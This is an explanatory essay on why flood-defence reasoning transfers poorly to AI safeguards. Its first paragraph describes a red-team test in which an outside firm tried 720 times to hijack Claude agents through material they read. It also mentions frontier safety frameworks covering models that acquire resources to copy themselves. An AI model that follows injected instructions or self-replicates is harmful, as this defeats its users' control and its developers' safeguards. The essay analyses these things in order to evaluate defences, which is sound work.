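A good test result is weaker evidence of safety against attackers than against storms, because attackers adapt. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode through material that the agents read, and none succeeded. For random events, that would be strong evidence. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would almost certainly be below about 0.4%. But there were only 72 different scenarios, each repeated ten times, which on the most cautious reading raises the limit to about 4%. The testers had also tuned their attacks against an older model. Attacks tuned against the current one might succeed more often, and the test results can't be used to estimate how much more often.

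AI defences therefore have no equivalent of the 100-year flood, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a return period and the systems change every few months. Without a return period, nobody can calculate whether an AI defence is worth having, the way one can for the example town's wall.

Other differences favour AI. New Orleans waited about six years for most of its new barriers, while a developer can strengthen a filter in weeks. A user can withdraw an agent's access in a minute, which is much easier than moving a house. But quick repairs help most with faults that appear early and do limited damage. They can't undo a data theft, and they come too late for a catastrophe that happens all at once.

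Unlike levees, some AI safeguards are meant to directly reduce the losses from rare catastrophes. Examples are the frameworks that AI developers have published, which McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare with traditional safety engineering in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Google DeepMind's framework covered models that could acquire resources to run copies of themselves, help people make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's had a similar list.

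It is hard to know how well these frameworks work. McDermid and colleagues know of no safety science for them comparable to the fault and failure analysis that engineers use for aircraft. They suggest counting each time a safeguard is triggered as an incident, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. That would give developers numbers to work with, but the numbers would be reassuring only if the safeguards did not share weaknesses.

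Auto mode is a small example of the same approach. It concentrates on actions that are hard to reverse, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to outsiders. It lets through most minor mistakes in the user's own files, so users still see their agent get things wrong. If frequent small errors keep people alert, this kind of safeguard should reduce that alertness less than a levee would, though nobody seems to have tested this.
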